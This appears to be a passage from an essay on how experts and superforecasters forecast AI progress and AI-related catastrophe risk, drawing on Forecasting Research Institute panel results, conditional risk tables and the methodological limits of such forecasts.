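In their first survey, panelists predicted AI's impact by 2040 on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. They answered again in April and May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The difference between the groups halved in nine months, mostly because the superforecasters moved. About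 three-quarters of the participants changed their answers by less than a point in either direction.

The superforecasters no longer expected slower progress than the experts did. Their median date for AI that can complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time was 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts. For AGI it was 2047, compared with 2050. The AGI dates assume that AGI arrives this century, which both groups considered 80% likely. Panelists were also predicting when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, which may be later than when they would personally think so. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute had already had to revise its description of an earlier result because the question had asked panelists to predict other people's verdict on AI progress.

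Medians also hide how unsure each person is. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* attributes about half of the variation in experts' forecasts to disagreement between them and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. The split relies on a standard formula:

total variance = average variance within each person's forecast + variance of people's average forecasts

If one expert expects AGI around 2035 and another around 2055, each with a standard deviation of 10 years, the variance within each expert's forecast is 100 and the variance between the two experts is also 100, for a total of 200. A scale between two people could at best show the variance between experts. Someone unsure whether AGI will come in 2030 or 2060 would have to pick a single position and would look the same as someone certain of 2045.

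The panel has also separated the speed of progress from the harm it might do. In May and June 2026, panelists estimated the risk of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, first assuming slow progress until 2030 and then rapid progress. In the slow scenario AI is merely a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' medians:

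| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Without assuming either scenario, the experts gave median risks of 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). If one person held these median views and only the two scenarios were possible, that person would think rapid progress about 25% likely, since 0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × 5% = 2%. Raising the probability of rapid progress to 50% would raise that person's estimate of the risk by 2050 to only 3%.

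If the panel's experts expected rapid AI progress, they would be much more worried, but still less worried than the AI safety leaders surveyed in February 2026, whose median was 25%. Part of the difference comes from the definitions, because only the leaders' survey counts a takeover that kills few people. The rest presumably comes from what each group expects very capable AI to do.

Experts and superforecasters disagree much less about smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause at least $100 billion of damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. The public's median was only 35%, although polls find that Americans are generally worried about AI. Yet 70% of superforecasters and 58% of experts expected AI's overall effect on the country over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 42% of the public.

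Beliefs about AI's abilities and importance have changed as AI has advanced, most of all among superforecasters. There is no equally good evidence that beliefs about catastrophe have changed. The institute's 2026 results on catastrophe include no earlier answers from the same people. The experts' estimate of 10% by 2100 is close to the 12% that AI experts gave in the 2022 tournament, but it assumes rapid progress and comes from a different group of experts. The best evidence that follows the same people over time is still the eight-week study, in which some people lowered their estimates of risk because governments had started to respond, even though AI was improving.

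### How far the results can be trusted

All the studies of cruxes were small, and their participants were far from typical. For the eight-week study, the researchers chose two groups of 11 people because they disagreed. The results are more useful for understanding why strong sceptics and worried specialists differ than for learning what AI researchers in general think. The much larger AI Impacts surveys are a better source for the latter.

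Some answers also changed when people thought for longer. One question asked about two separate events by 2030 in which AIs kill large and increasing numbers of people. After about ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said such events would raise the risk of an existential catastrophe to 37%. When participants had about an hour, the median was 17%, lower than the group's starting estimate. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. Some participants may have thought mainly about how dangerous such an AI would be, and others about how strongly governments would react.

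Conditional forecasts are especially hard to check. If METR finds no dangerous abilities by 2030, nobody will learn whether Yael was right to forecast 30.5% for the case in which it did. Researchers will at least be able to check whether participants change their minds as they predicted. Concerned participants often said that new policies would hardly affect their estimates, but several then lowered them when policymakers paid more attention to AI, an early sign that such predictions may be unreliable.

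AI models may eventually help, since they can make thousands of forecasts without getting tired. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) describes a dashboard the institute launched in September 2026, on which several models estimate catastrophic risks every week, including what would happen if AI advanced faster or slower than expected. AI now equals or beats the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) lists conditional forecasts among the remaining problems.

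A shared list of cruxes can also miss the real disagreement. *All forecasting is conditional forecasting* points out that people who disagree often see the world differently, so a question that divides the problem neatly for one of them may make little sense to the other. It suggests taking the other person's breakdown of the problem and filling in your own probabilities. Blake and Yael could each write down a chain and fill in the other's. They might then find that they differ enormously on a step that neither would have thought to turn into a question about 2030.

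The main question will not be resolved until 2100, but most evidence on forecasting skill concerns political events less than two years ahead. Experts forecasting 25 years ahead have beaten simple extrapolation on some types of questions, but they were much less accurate than over two years.

None of these studies asked participants to place themselves between two people, and no one seems to have published a comparison of such scales with separate forecasts. Researchers could make one cheaply by asking the same respondents to place themselves between Christiano and Yudkowsky and to give forecasts about timelines, takeoff speed, alignment and policy. They could then show other people only the placements and measure how well those people guess the forecasts.
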